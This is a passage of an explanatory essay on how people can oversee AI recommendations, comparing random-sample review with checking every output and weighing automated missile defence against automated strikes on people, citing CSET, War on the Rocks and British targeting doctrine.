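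Examining a random sample closely can make better use of the same staff than checking every recommendation briefly. Suppose ten reviewers handle 5,000 recommendations a day, of which 2% are wrong. Checking them all allows just under a minute for each. If the reviewers instead examined a random 160 a day for half an hour each, and recognised the errors in them, they could estimate the error rate after 20 days as between about 1.5% and 2.5%. Managers would know how good the system was and could see if it deteriorated. But the reviewers would find only about three of each day's 100 errors, and the other 97 would take effect.

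That is acceptable when single errors are small, or when someone can correct them soon afterwards. Some supporters of autonomous medical software accept it for tasks with a clear reference standard, such as screening for diabetic eye disease or clearing normal chest X-rays. In the military, Hawley accepts highly automatic defence against a large missile attack. War on the Rocks similarly describes automated air defence as a system that works within a narrow range and follows parameters people set in advance.

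CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. This helps explain why missile defence is the easier case. A ballistic missile's path follows from its speed and position, but a truck's speed and position don't establish whether the man inside is a fighter or what he intends to do.

Several objections to extending this approach to attacks on people and buildings would remain even if the software became more accurate than human reviewers:

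- A mistaken strike can't be undone, so monitoring can't limit the harm as it does with an insulin pump.
- Enemies will try to fool the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of false sensor data and corrupted training data, so good results in a test may not last.
- There is little data about real combat, and CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data.

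A lawful strike on a correctly identified target can still be a bad decision. War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander who is in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave a compound near an important cultural site. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the military should carry it out. No test set contains the right answer to the policy adviser's question. For people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill, the error rate isn't the main issue.

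War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but that figure treats the whole military as one reviewer working without a break. A military can allow more time for each decision by adding reviewers or attacking fewer targets. If tests with planted errors showed that an officer needed half an hour per file to catch most mistakes, 20 officers could review at most 320 files in an eight-hour shift.
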